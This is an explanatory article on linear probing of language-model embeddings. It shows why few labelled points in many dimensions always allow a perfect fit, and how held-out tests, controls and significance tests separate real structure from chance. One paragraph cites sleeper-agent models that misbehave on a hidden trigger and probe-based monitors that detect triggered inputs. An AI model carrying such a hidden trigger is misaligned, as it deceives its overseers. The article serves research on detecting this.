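# Why a linear fit to a few embedding points is not evidence, and how probing studies test for real structure

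## Linear probes and the claim that a network represents a property

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal values to predict a property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is true, where a city lies or how large an animal is. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the property, and often that it does so along a single direction in its internal space. How well the evidence supports that conclusion depends heavily on the number of labelled examples.

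### Embeddings and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The model's layers then update these lists in turn, mixing in information from the surrounding text. A token's list at any layer is called an embedding. Some authors use that word only for the input lists and call the later ones activations or hidden states, but a linear fit works the same way on all of them.

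A model's designers choose the length of the list, written d. It is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in Meta's Llama 2 family. At each layer, a text has one embedding per token, but a probe needs a single embedding for the whole text. The usual solutions are to take the last token's embedding or to average the embeddings of all the tokens. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect concepts such as ambition and envy, and tried both.

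Geometrically, an embedding is a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of d numbers, the weights w. Projecting an embedding x on the direction means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

If a network represents size along a direction, then there is one fixed set of weights for which the weighted sum of an embedding's numbers is low for small animals and rises steadily as the animals get larger. This must hold for animals in general, including those not used to choose the weights. No single number in the embedding has to encode size by itself, since the property may be spread thinly over thousands of them.

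The general claim that networks store properties in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It grew out of early work on word embeddings, where subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. It traces the increase to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space."

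The claim that networks represent features linearly could cover all features or only some. The strong reading, that networks linearly represent every feature they use, has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some place the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak reading, that linear directions exist for some features, has plenty of supporting cases but is very hard to refute, because its defenders can respond to any failure by saying the hypothesis never covered that feature. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a testable claim must name the model, layer, feature and range of inputs.

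Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the property is labelled. In a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes for telling black stones from white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent at one of the middle layers. The first labelling alone would have suggested that the representation was non-linear.

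The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that earlier work had often treated as equivalent. Linear representation means that the embedding is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, with the feature values as weights. Linear accessibility, which a linear probe tests, means that a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers recovers a feature's value. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility. If at most k features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed to recover them grows roughly in proportion to k for an unrestricted decoder, but roughly with k² for a linear one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

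### Fitting a probe and scoring it

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers because probes can measure a network at many places without disturbing it. In 2026 researchers use probes to study what language models encode, and companies use them as monitors that need little compute. The findings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed Google's deployment of probes to detect when users ask its Gemini model for help with cyberattacks.

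For a numerical property such as size, a linear probe has the form

ŷ = w·x + b

where ŷ is the predicted score and b is a constant. The researcher has n labelled points, each consisting of an embedding and a true score y. Least squares is the rule that chooses w and b so as to make the sum of the squared errors, (y − ŷ)², as small as possible over those n points. Many probing studies use a variant, ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. The probe has d weights to adjust, so a larger model automatically comes with a more flexible probe.

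The usual score for such a fit is R², the share of the variation in the true scores that the predictions reproduce:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared errors of a constant guess)

An R² of 1 means that every prediction is right, and an R² of 0 means that the probe does no better than the constant guess, which is the average size score for every animal. With least squares, the R² on the points used for fitting, called the training R², cannot fall below 0, because setting all weights to zero and using the average as the constant already gives an R² of 0.

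Held-out R² applies the same formula to points not used in the fitting, so it can now fall below zero. Suppose three new animals have true sizes of 2, 5 and 8, and the probe predicts 8, 5 and 2. Its squared errors add up to 36 + 0 + 36 = 72. Guessing 5 for all three would give 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, so R² is 1 − 72/18 = −3. A negative value means that the probe did worse than the constant guess.

There are two conventions for that guess. The standard Python function, scikit-learn's *r2_score*, uses the average of the test points. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), a study that predicts brain recordings from the features of language models, uses the average of the training points, which is the only one of the two known before testing. The two averages are nearly equal when there are thousands of test points, but with three or four they can differ enough to change the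 score.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) gives a good example of a serious regression probe. Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 names of places around the world through Llama 2 models, saved the embedding of each name's last token, and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude from the embeddings. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, held-out R² was 0.911. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the same model reached only 0.359. Even with datasets this large, they worried that a probe with thousands of adjustable weights could memorise a good deal, so they ran further checks.

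### Decodable and used

A property is linearly decodable from a network if a linear probe can predict it from the embeddings of inputs the probe has not seen. The network uses the property if its later computation, and so its output, depends on that information. A property can be decodable without being used because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an embedding can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property. Word frequency correlates with part of speech, for example, so a probe for nouns and verbs might partly detect whether words are common or rare.

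Gurnee and Tegmark describe a subtler case in their own data. A network could have no representation of latitude but a separate yes-or-no direction for each country. A probe could then weight each direction by that country's latitude and so place every city at its country's centre. The predictions would be fairly accurate and would form a map when plotted, but only the information about which country each city is in would come from the network. The geography would come from the labels given to the probe. Their further tests were evidence against this explanation but did not fully rule it out.

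To show use, researchers have to intervene. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing the property from the embedding and watching whether the network's behaviour changes. For a single direction w the removal is a subtraction,

x̃ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The new embedding x̃ has no component left along w. If the network then does worse at its task, the information it lost was contributing. If nothing changes, the matter stays open, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

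Another method is to copy internal states from one input to another. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked a Llama 2 model to judge the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then copied in, one at a time, internal states from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", and measured how far each copy moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They found a small group of states that mattered to the answer. Probes trained on those states also worked on true and false statements about other topics, and interventions along the probe directions made the model treat false statements as true and true statements as false. The case for a "truth direction" in these models rests on this combination of results, and only a little on accuracy on the training statements.

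A probe can work as a monitor even if the model doesn't use the property it decodes, because a monitor only has to raise the alarm at the right moment. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. A single direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. Whether the model uses that direction matters a great deal when explaining its behaviour, and for that purpose Barez and colleagues recommend treating a successful probe as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

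Decodability is the weaker of the two claims, but it still concerns inputs outside the training set, so a close fit to a few labelled examples does not establish it.

### Ten animals and a perfect fit

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the size of animals. She picks ten animals (n = 10) and scores them by size from 1 to 10: ant, mouse, rabbit, fox, goat, lion, horse, rhinoceros, elephant, whale. She runs each name through a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers (d = 4,096), as in Meta's Llama-3-8B, and saves one embedding per name from a middle layer. She then fits a linear probe by least squares.

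The probe reproduces all ten scores exactly, from 1 for the ant to 10 for the whale. The sum of squared errors is 0, compared with 82.5 for guessing the average of 5.5 each time, so R² is 1. The researcher reports that the model represents animal size along a linear direction, defined by the probe's 4,096 weights.

She has so far learned nothing about the network. Her probe had 4,096 weights and a constant to match ten scores, and a fit with at least as many adjustable numbers as points can generally pass through every point (*High-dimensional regression*, Stanford course notes). R² would also have been 1 if she had scored the animals by the number of letters in their names or assigned the scores at random. The model may well represent size, but her fit is not evidence for or against that, because she would have got the same R² either way.

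The result is tempting because an R² near 1 is impressive in ordinary statistics. A close match to ten animals from a probe with one weight and one constant would have given the researcher good reason to look further, since two adjustable numbers cannot normally fit ten unrelated scores. But when the method was new, Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features may overfit, and that its measurements would then be "entirely meaningless".

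The researcher has three common remedies. She can test the direction on held-out animals, repeat the analysis with shuffled scores or a randomised network as a control, or compare her probe with one that has far fewer parameters. Abdelwahab and colleagues applied versions of all three to their concept probes. They had between 8,296 and 15,350 labelled texts per concept and kept a fifth for testing. As controls, they retrained the probes on randomised labels and on embeddings of randomised text. They also compressed the embeddings until a probe had fewer than 80 parameters, and it still detected the concepts with good accuracy.

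## Why few points in many dimensions can always be fitted perfectly

The perfect fit to ten animals comes down to counting equations. A probe that reproduces every score must satisfy one equation per animal,

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ  for i = 1, …, n

where xᵢ is the embedding of animal i and yᵢ is its score. For the ten animals this makes 10 equations in 4,097 unknowns, the weights and the constant. A surplus of unknowns does not guarantee a solution by itself, since two equations can still contradict each other. Whether they do depends on where the points lie, and when n is no greater than d + 1 a contradiction requires an unusual arrangement.

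### Why every set of targets has a solution

Subtracting the first equation from each of the others removes b and leaves

w·zᵢ = yᵢ − y₁  for i = 2, …, n

where zᵢ = xᵢ − x₁ is the difference between embedding i and the first one. Suppose that these n − 1 differences are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Each zᵢ then has a part uᵢ that is perpendicular to all the other differences. This part cannot be zero, because zᵢ would then be a weighted sum of the others after all. Adding a multiple of uᵢ to the weights changes w·zᵢ and leaves the left-hand side of every other equation as it was. The researcher can therefore start from zero weights and correct the equations one at a time, which gives

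w = Σ (yᵢ − y₁) uᵢ / ‖uᵢ‖²

with the sum running from i = 2 to n. Setting b = y₁ − w·x₁ takes care of the first equation, and all n now hold exactly.

The directions uᵢ depend only on the embeddings, and the targets enter only as multipliers, so the method works for any targets. In matrix terms, the matrix whose n rows are the embeddings, each followed by a 1 for the constant, has rank n. Because its rank equals its number of rows, we can choose weights that produce any list of n outputs.

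A d-dimensional space can contain at most d linearly independent vectors, so the argument holds only when n − 1 ≤ d, or n ≤ d + 1. The limit is 769 points for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,097 for Llama-3-8B. Up to that limit, the fit uses one independent parameter per point, which leaves no residual degrees of freedom to test it. Beyond the limit, the target lists that a probe can match exactly form a subspace of dimension at most d + 1 within the n-dimensional space of all target lists. An arbitrary list will almost never fall inside that subspace, so R² drops below 1, though it can still be high by chance alone.

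### General position and how it fails

This condition on the points is called general position. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, defines it as no three points lying on a line, no four in a plane, and so on for higher-dimensional flats. For n ≤ d + 1, this is equivalent to the differences zᵢ being linearly independent. Points drawn from any continuous distribution are in general position with probability 1, as Carmichael and Marron (2017) note in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, because a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on a flat determined by the others.

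Embeddings are not random draws, so a perfect fit is not always possible. The simplest exception is two identical points with different labels. A language model's input layer has one embedding for the token "bat", whether the text is about the animal or the club, so a probe must give both uses the same score. At later layers the surrounding text has changed the embeddings, and exact duplicates seem not to occur for different prompts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports billions of checks in which no two distinct prompts produced the same last-token state.

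Distinct points can also lie in a flat too small for a linear probe to fit every set of targets. Suppose a researcher embeds a text by averaging the input embeddings of its tokens, and "ant" and "whale" are one token each. The embedding of "ant whale" then lies exactly halfway between those of "ant" and "whale". If the target is 1 for the ant and 10 for the whale, every linear probe that fits both must give the pair 5.5, so no linear probe can fit all three if the pair has any other target. Some networks confine all their embeddings to a flat. GPT-2's normalisation steps, for instance, subtract from each embedding the average of its own numbers, so the result sums to zero. This removes one of the 768 dimensions and lowers the limit from 769 points to 768, which makes no difference to a study of ten animals.

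A perfect fit is always possible unless the points are exactly affinely dependent, which for three points means lying exactly on one line. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.001) lie very nearly on a line, and their targets are 0, 0 and 1. If the third point were at (1, 0), its prediction would have to be 0 whenever the other two were fitted exactly. At (1, 0.001), the weights (0, 1000) with b = 0 fit all three points exactly, because they multiply the third point's small deviation from the line by 1000. Low effective dimension, where most of the variance in the embeddings falls along relatively few directions, therefore does not prevent a perfect fit and only makes the weights larger.

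### Three points, worked by hand

A case with d = 3 is small enough to solve on paper. Take the points (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) with the targets 1, 2 and 3, and leave out the constant for the moment. The equations are

w₁ + w₃ = 1
w₂ + w₃ = 2
w₁ + w₂ = 3

Adding the three equations gives 2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = 6, so the weights sum to 3. Subtracting each equation from that sum gives w₂ = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₃ = 0. If the researcher shuffles the targets to 3, 1 and 2, the weights still sum to 3, and the same subtraction gives w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 1.

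| Point | Original target | Prediction of (1, 2, 0) | Shuffled target | Prediction of (2, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1), new | none | 0 | none | 1 |

Both fits have a training R² of 1, and the first three rows give no way to tell the real targets from the shuffled ones. For the new point (0, 0, 1), the first probe predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. A true score for that point could show that either prediction is wrong.

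Here the three points and the three weights left no choice: each set of targets had exactly one solution. Putting the constant back adds a fourth unknown, and the original targets 1, 2 and 3 then have a whole family of solutions,

w = (t − 1, t, t − 2),  b = 4 − 2t

for any number t. Setting t = 2 recovers the weights (1, 2, 0) with b = 0, while t = 0 gives (−1, 0, −2) with b = 4, which fits the three points just as well. For the new point the family predicts 2 − t, which can be any number at all. One unknown too many was enough to make the prediction arbitrary, even with the targets held fixed.

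### The minimum-norm solution

Software has to return one answer, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector among all those that fit. Without a constant, its formula is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

where X is the table with one embedding per row, Xᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and y is the list of targets. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot products between pairs of embeddings and has only n rows and n columns. Multiplying the formula by X gives Xw = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = y, so the fit is exact.

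This w is also the shortest exact solution. Any other has the form w + v, where v is nonzero and Xv = 0, which means v is perpendicular to every embedding. The formula makes w a weighted sum of the embeddings, so v is perpendicular to w too. By Pythagoras, ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so every other solution is longer than w.

If the fit includes a constant, the researcher first centres the data by subtracting the average embedding from each embedding and the average target from each target. The ten centred equations add up to 0 = 0, so one is redundant, and she drops it before applying the formula. In the three-point family, this gives t = 1, so the weights are (0, 1, −1) and b = 2.

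For ten animals in 4,096 dimensions, centring leaves nine equations for 4,096 weights, so 4,096 − 9 = 4,087 dimensions remain free. The researcher can add any vector v from this free space to her weights without changing any of the ten predictions. If she picks a v as long as the minimum-norm solution w, then w + v and w − v both fit perfectly, yet they are at right angles to each other, since (w + v)·(w − v) = ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² = 0. She reported that the model represents size along the direction her probe had found, but infinitely many other directions fit her data equally well.

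Fitting the ten animals exactly also doesn't determine the predicted size of an eleventh. Unless the embedding of "hippopotamus" lies in the affine subspace through the first ten, it has a component perpendicular to all nine centred embeddings. Adding a multiple of that component to w can give the hippopotamus any predicted size without changing the fit to the first ten. What the minimum-norm solution predicts for new points is a separate question.

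In a lecture note on least squares with more parameters than samples, Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica analyse what happens when a true direction does exist. They split it into a part in the span of the training points and a part perpendicular to them. They call the perpendicular part unidentifiable because it has no effect on the training data, and the minimum-norm solution sets it to zero. Suppose that the network did have a true size direction and that its embeddings varied equally in all directions. Nine centred embeddings would then capture on average 9/4,096 of that direction's squared length, about 0.2 per cent. Even with error-free scores, the fitted direction would typically be about 87 degrees from the true one. Real embeddings vary far more along some directions than others, which can make the captured share larger or smaller.

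Ridge regression does not recover the missing part either. Its penalty on large weights makes the fit slightly inexact, but the solution is still a weighted sum of the training embeddings. Mattsson and colleagues show that ridge regression cannot reduce the error below the length of the unidentifiable part.

Adding predictors can improve the fit while making the estimated direction less accurate. The course notes *Multiple Linear Regression* fit models with 1, 4, 8 and 15 predictors to ten training points generated from known coefficients. R² rose from 0.88 with one predictor to 1.00 with fifteen, while the mean squared error between the estimated and true coefficients rose from 0.02 to 1.63.

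### Rankings and yes-or-no labels

Finding a direction that only ranks the ten animals correctly by size is no more informative than fitting their exact scores. Ten animals have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orderings, and a researcher could use the ranks from any one of them as targets and fit those exactly. Cover counted the orderings that directions can produce, which he described as the number of ways a judge could rank paintings by weighted averages of their numerical attributes. For n points in general position, every one of the n! orderings is possible once d reaches n − 1. For ten such points in two dimensions, only 90 are. If the true order were random, the chance that some direction in a plane ranked the animals correctly would be 1 in 40,320, whereas in nine or more dimensions it is certain that one would.

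The regression result also applies to probes that classify. If one class has the target +1 and the other −1, and w·x + b fits these targets exactly, then its sign classifies every training point correctly. Every labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position is therefore linearly separable, meaning that some hyperplane (the set of points where w·x + b = 0) has one class on each side.

Classification is easier than regression, because a point only needs to fall on the correct side and its exact distance from the hyperplane doesn't matter. Perfect separation therefore continues well beyond d + 1 points. The formula that says how far is usually credited to Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, although the geometry behind it is much older: Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace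 it to work by Jakob Steiner in 1826 and Ludwig Schläfli later in the century. For N points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 Σ binom(N − 1, k),  k = 0, …, d − 1

where binom(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1. There are 2ᴺ labellings in all. Because these hyperplanes must pass through the origin, general position here means that every set of d points, taken as vectors, is linearly independent.

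Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of N points and add another point. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. If none does, the new point's side is already settled and the old labelling yields one. The number of labellings with a separating hyperplane through the new point is C(N, d − 1), since forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension. Hence

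C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

and repeating this step down to a single point, which has two labellings, gives the formula.

A probe with a constant term b can use hyperplanes that don't pass through the origin. Appending a 1 to every embedding turns b into one more weight, so the formula applies with d + 1 in place of d. Four points in a plane have 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings are those that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label.

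For d = 4,096 the sum runs from k = 0 to 4,096. When N is at most 4,097 it includes every term, so C = 2ᴺ and every labelling is separable. At N = 8,194 it includes exactly half of the binomial coefficients, and since these are symmetric, half of all labellings are separable. The separable share equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most 4,096 heads, which makes the transition steep. With 8,000 points, about 98.5 per cent of labellings are separable, and with 8,400 points about 1.2 per cent. A researcher who labels 8,000 sentences by coin toss can therefore expect that some linear classifier fits them with 100 per cent training accuracy, even though there are nearly two sentences for every weight. Cover defined the separating capacity as two points per adjustable weight, the ratio at which half of all labellings are separable.

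The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension expresses the same limit in statistical learning theory. A family of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and the family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) proves that hyperplanes shatter a set exactly when, with any one point taken as the origin, the position vectors of the remaining points are linearly independent. The regression proof places the same condition on the differences zᵢ. The VC dimension of hyperplanes is therefore d + 1, or 4,097 for the animal probe. With one more point, hyperplanes can no longer produce every labelling, but they miss only two of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁸ labellings of 4,098 points in general position.

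The VC dimension also gives an upper bound on the error rate on new data, whatever distribution the data come from. In Burges's example, with 10,000 training points and 95 per cent confidence, the bound exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, once the VC dimension is more than 0.37 times the number of training points. By that ratio, a probe in 4,096 dimensions needs roughly 11,000 labelled examples before the bound can fall below 1. A probe trained on fewer examples may still work. Burges points out that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new point by copying the label of the closest training point, have infinite VC dimension and can still perform well.

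Separating points by label leaves the direction as undetermined as fitting exact scores does. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls a new point ambiguous if one separating hyperplane puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. If there are no more than d training points, every new point in general position with them is ambiguous, whatever the training labels are.

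According to *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), researchers often probe language models with about as many dimensions as labelled examples, or more, and the classes are often nearly separable. On separable data, logistic regression, the standard method for linear classifiers, has no finite best solution, because once w and b separate the classes, multiplying both by a larger factor always improves the fit. A ridge penalty restores a finite solution, but the direction of w depends on the size of the penalty and on the particular examples. Gao and colleagues refitted their probes 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the training and validation examples, and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median of the average similarities was 0.81 with a preset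 penalty and 0.90 with a penalty tuned on validation data.

### Data piling

An exact fit gives every point of the first class the value +1 and every point of the second −1. This separates the classes, and it also means that projecting the training points on w collapses each class onto a single value. Statisticians call this data piling. Kim, Ahn and Jung (2022) note in *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models* that it occurs for any data with more dimensions than points. Carmichael and Marron give the exact condition, which is that the points are in general position and d ≥ n − 1 (again, n ≤ d + 1).

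Suppose the researcher labels the five smallest animals "small" and the five largest "large" and plots their projections on such a direction. All five small animals, including the ant and the goat, get one value, and all five large ones, including the lion and the whale, get another, so the plot shows two spikes with empty space between them. She would get the same two spikes if she assigned the labels by coin toss, provided both labels came up. The spikes are therefore not evidence that the network sorts animals into two sizes, even though they look much more convincing than mere separation.

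Carmichael and Marron note that infinitely many directions produce complete piling, and that exactly one of them, the maximal data piling direction, puts the two piles furthest apart. This direction is again given by the minimum-norm solution, w. With targets of +1 and −1, the gap between the piles is 2/‖w‖ when the direction is scaled to length 1, so the shortest w gives the widest gap. A wide gap is therefore partly a result of the fitting rule. Kim and colleagues add that independent test points generally do not pile when projected onto the same direction.

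## How much fit chance alone produces

The fit to ten animals improves gradually as the probe uses more of each embedding, until it is perfect. Suppose the researcher gives her probe only the first p of the 4,096 numbers in each embedding, plus the constant, and replaces the size scores with random numbers. With p = 1 the fit will usually be poor. Each further number adds a weight, and the training fit can't get worse, because least squares can always set the new weight to zero. At p = 9 the fit is perfect. For every p in between, she can calculate in advance how high an R² chance tends to produce.

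The calculation depends on the residual degrees of freedom, n − p − 1, which is the number of points minus the number of independent parameters (the p weights and the constant). If the researcher uses all 4,096 numbers, her ten centred points still give only nine independent equations, so p counts as 9 rather than 4,096, and the residual degrees of freedom are 10 − 9 − 1 = 0.

### R² as a share of a random vector

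The derivation uses a space with one axis per animal, rather than the embedding space. The ten targets form a single point in this space. Subtracting their average leaves a vector whose entries sum to zero, and such vectors fill a space of n − 1 dimensions. Each of the p embedding numbers also takes ten values, one per animal, and centring these values gives a vector in the same space. The probe's centred predictions are weighted sums of these p vectors, so they lie in a p-dimensional subspace.

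The least-squares fit is the point in the subspace closest to the centred target vector, which is that vector's perpendicular projection. By Pythagoras, the target vector's squared length equals the projection's squared length plus the sum of squared errors. R² is therefore the projection's squared length divided by the target vector's squared length.

If the targets are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, the centred vector is equally likely to point in any direction of its (n − 1)-dimensional space. Choose perpendicular axes for that space so that the first p of them span the subspace, and let g₁, …, gₙ₋₁ be the target vector's coordinates on them. Then

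R² = (g₁² + … + g_p²) / (g₁² + … + gₙ₋₁²)

Each coordinate contributes a share of the total. The n − 1 shares add up to 1, and since no axis is special they all have the same average, 1/(n − 1). The first p of them together average

mean R² = p/(n − 1)

This result depends on the embeddings only through p, so it holds whatever the network represents. The mean doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. It is still exactly p/(n − 1) when the targets are a random shuffle of fixed scores, such as the sizes 1 to 10, because every assignment of scores to animals is equally likely.

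For Gaussian targets the whole distribution is known. Soch (2025), in *Distribution under null hypothesis*, proves that R² follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. With p weights and a constant, its two parameters are p/2 and (n − p − 1)/2. Soch's *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (2025) adds the spread, which in the same notation is

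variance of R² = 2p(n − p − 1) / ((n + 1)(n − 1)²)

With ten points and five weights, chance gives an average R² of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.21.

The spread of the training R² shrinks as n grows, but its mean depends only on the ratio of p to n − 1. If an unpenalised probe on all 4,096 numbers of a Llama-3-8B embedding is fitted to random scores for 5,000 sentences, its training R² will have a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so almost every attempt would look like a strong result. The mean falls to 0.50 at 8,193 sentences and to 0.10 only at 40,961. Even with the 39,585 place names that Gurnee and Tegmark used, an unpenalised probe in 8,192 dimensions would have a mean training R² of about 0.21 on random coordinates.

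When there are fewer points than dimensions, chance alone gives an unpenalised probe an average fit of 1, which is a perfect fit. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained its original probe on 2,625 cases in 5,376 dimensions, and discusses overfitting as a limitation.

### The F-test and the case of ten points

The F-test is the classical way to ask whether an R² is too high to be chance. It compares the fit per weight with the misfit per residual degree of freedom:

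F = (R²/p) / ((1 − R²)/(n − p − 1))

For random targets, the numerator and the denominator both average 1/(n − 1), so F tends to be of the order of 1. A researcher testing at the 5 per cent level rejects chance if F exceeds a critical value that random Gaussian targets exceed only 5 per cent of the time. NIST's *Upper Critical Values of the F Distribution* lists these values. For three weights and six residual degrees of freedom, for example, the critical value is 4.757. Solving the formula for R² gives

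R² = pF / (pF + n − p − 1)

which is 14.271/20.271, or 0.70. The same steps give the other thresholds for ten points:

| Weights (p) | Residual degrees of freedom | Average R² from chance | R² needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.9995 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | no test exists |

Random targets exceed an R² of 0.9 about 3 times in 100,000 with one weight (first row), but 63 per cent of the time with eight (fifth row), where the most likely values of R² are those closest to 1. A fit with eight weights passes the test only if the researcher's squared errors over all ten animals add up to less than about 0.043, compared with 82.5 for the constant guess, so a network could represent size quite well and still fail.

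These thresholds assume that the researcher fixed the p numbers before looking at the scores. If she searches many candidate directions and reports the best, chance produces even higher values. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2010) quotes David Freedman's 1983 warning that, with many unrelated variables, uncritical use of standard methods leads to "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

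### Adjusted R²

Adjusted R² tries to take the chance contribution out of the score. Soch (2019), in *Derivation of R² and adjusted R²*, obtains it by dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom. With p weights and a constant this gives

adjusted R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors/(n − p − 1)) / (sum of squares around the average/(n − 1))

or, equivalently, 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1). For random targets, 1 − R² averages (n − p − 1)/(n − 1), so adjusted R² averages exactly 0.

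Adjusted R² is right on average but unreliable when few residual degrees of freedom remain. With n points and p weights, the correction multiplies 1 − R² by (n − 1)/(n − p − 1), which also magnifies the scatter. For random Gaussian targets, the standard deviation of adjusted R² is √(2p/((n + 1)(n − p − 1))). For ten points this is 0.15 with one weight, 0.48 with five and 1.21 with eight. With eight weights, random targets give an adjusted R² above 0.5 in 49 per cent of cases and above 0.9 in 23 per cent. The average is still 0 because the other cases include large negative values, down to −8. An adjusted R² of 0.9 from ten animals and eight weights is therefore very little evidence, even though it corrects for the number of weights.

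### Zero residual degrees of freedom

At p = 9, F and adjusted R² are both undefined. The sum of squared errors and the residual degrees of freedom are both 0, so the misfit per residual degree of freedom, which both formulas use, is 0/0. NIST's table starts at one residual degree of freedom. When the statistical language R fits ten random numbers with nine weights and a constant, it reports an R² of 1, warns that there are "no residual degrees of freedom" and prints NaN ("not a number") for adjusted R² and F.

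Any correction that uses only R², n and p gives the same result whether the scores are real sizes, name lengths or random numbers, because R² = 1, n = 10 and p = 9 in every case. Including the residuals does not help, because all ten are zero each time.

A point's leverage is how far its fitted value moves when its own target rises by 1, and it lies between 0 and 1. Tipton (2026) notes in *Designing for Prediction* that the leverages add up to the number of independent parameters, p + 1. With ten points and ten parameters, every leverage must therefore equal 1. The fitted size of the lion is then the score the researcher gave the lion, and the other nine animals have no influence on it. Tipton also uses a well-known shortcut that computes the error on a left-out point without refitting, by dividing the point's residual by one minus its leverage. Here both of those are zero, so the shortcut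 also gives 0/0.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, start from a more general definition of degrees of freedom that covers any fitting method:

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the targets, and Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) is the covariance between a target and its fitted value. For ordinary least squares with independent predictors, df equals the number of parameters. When the fit is perfect, ŷᵢ = yᵢ, so each covariance is σ² and df is n. In an illustration with 100 training points, Patil and colleagues increase the number of features from 1 to 300. df rises by one per feature until it reaches 100 and stays there.

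This count also determines how far the training error understates the error on fresh targets. If the researcher could score the same ten animals again with new, independent noise, the mean squared error would exceed the training error by 2σ²df/n on average. For a perfect fit, df = n and the training error is 0, so the gap is 2σ². The gap is the same for every exact solution, including the minimum-norm one. A researcher would normally estimate σ² from the residuals, but in a perfect fit they are all zero.

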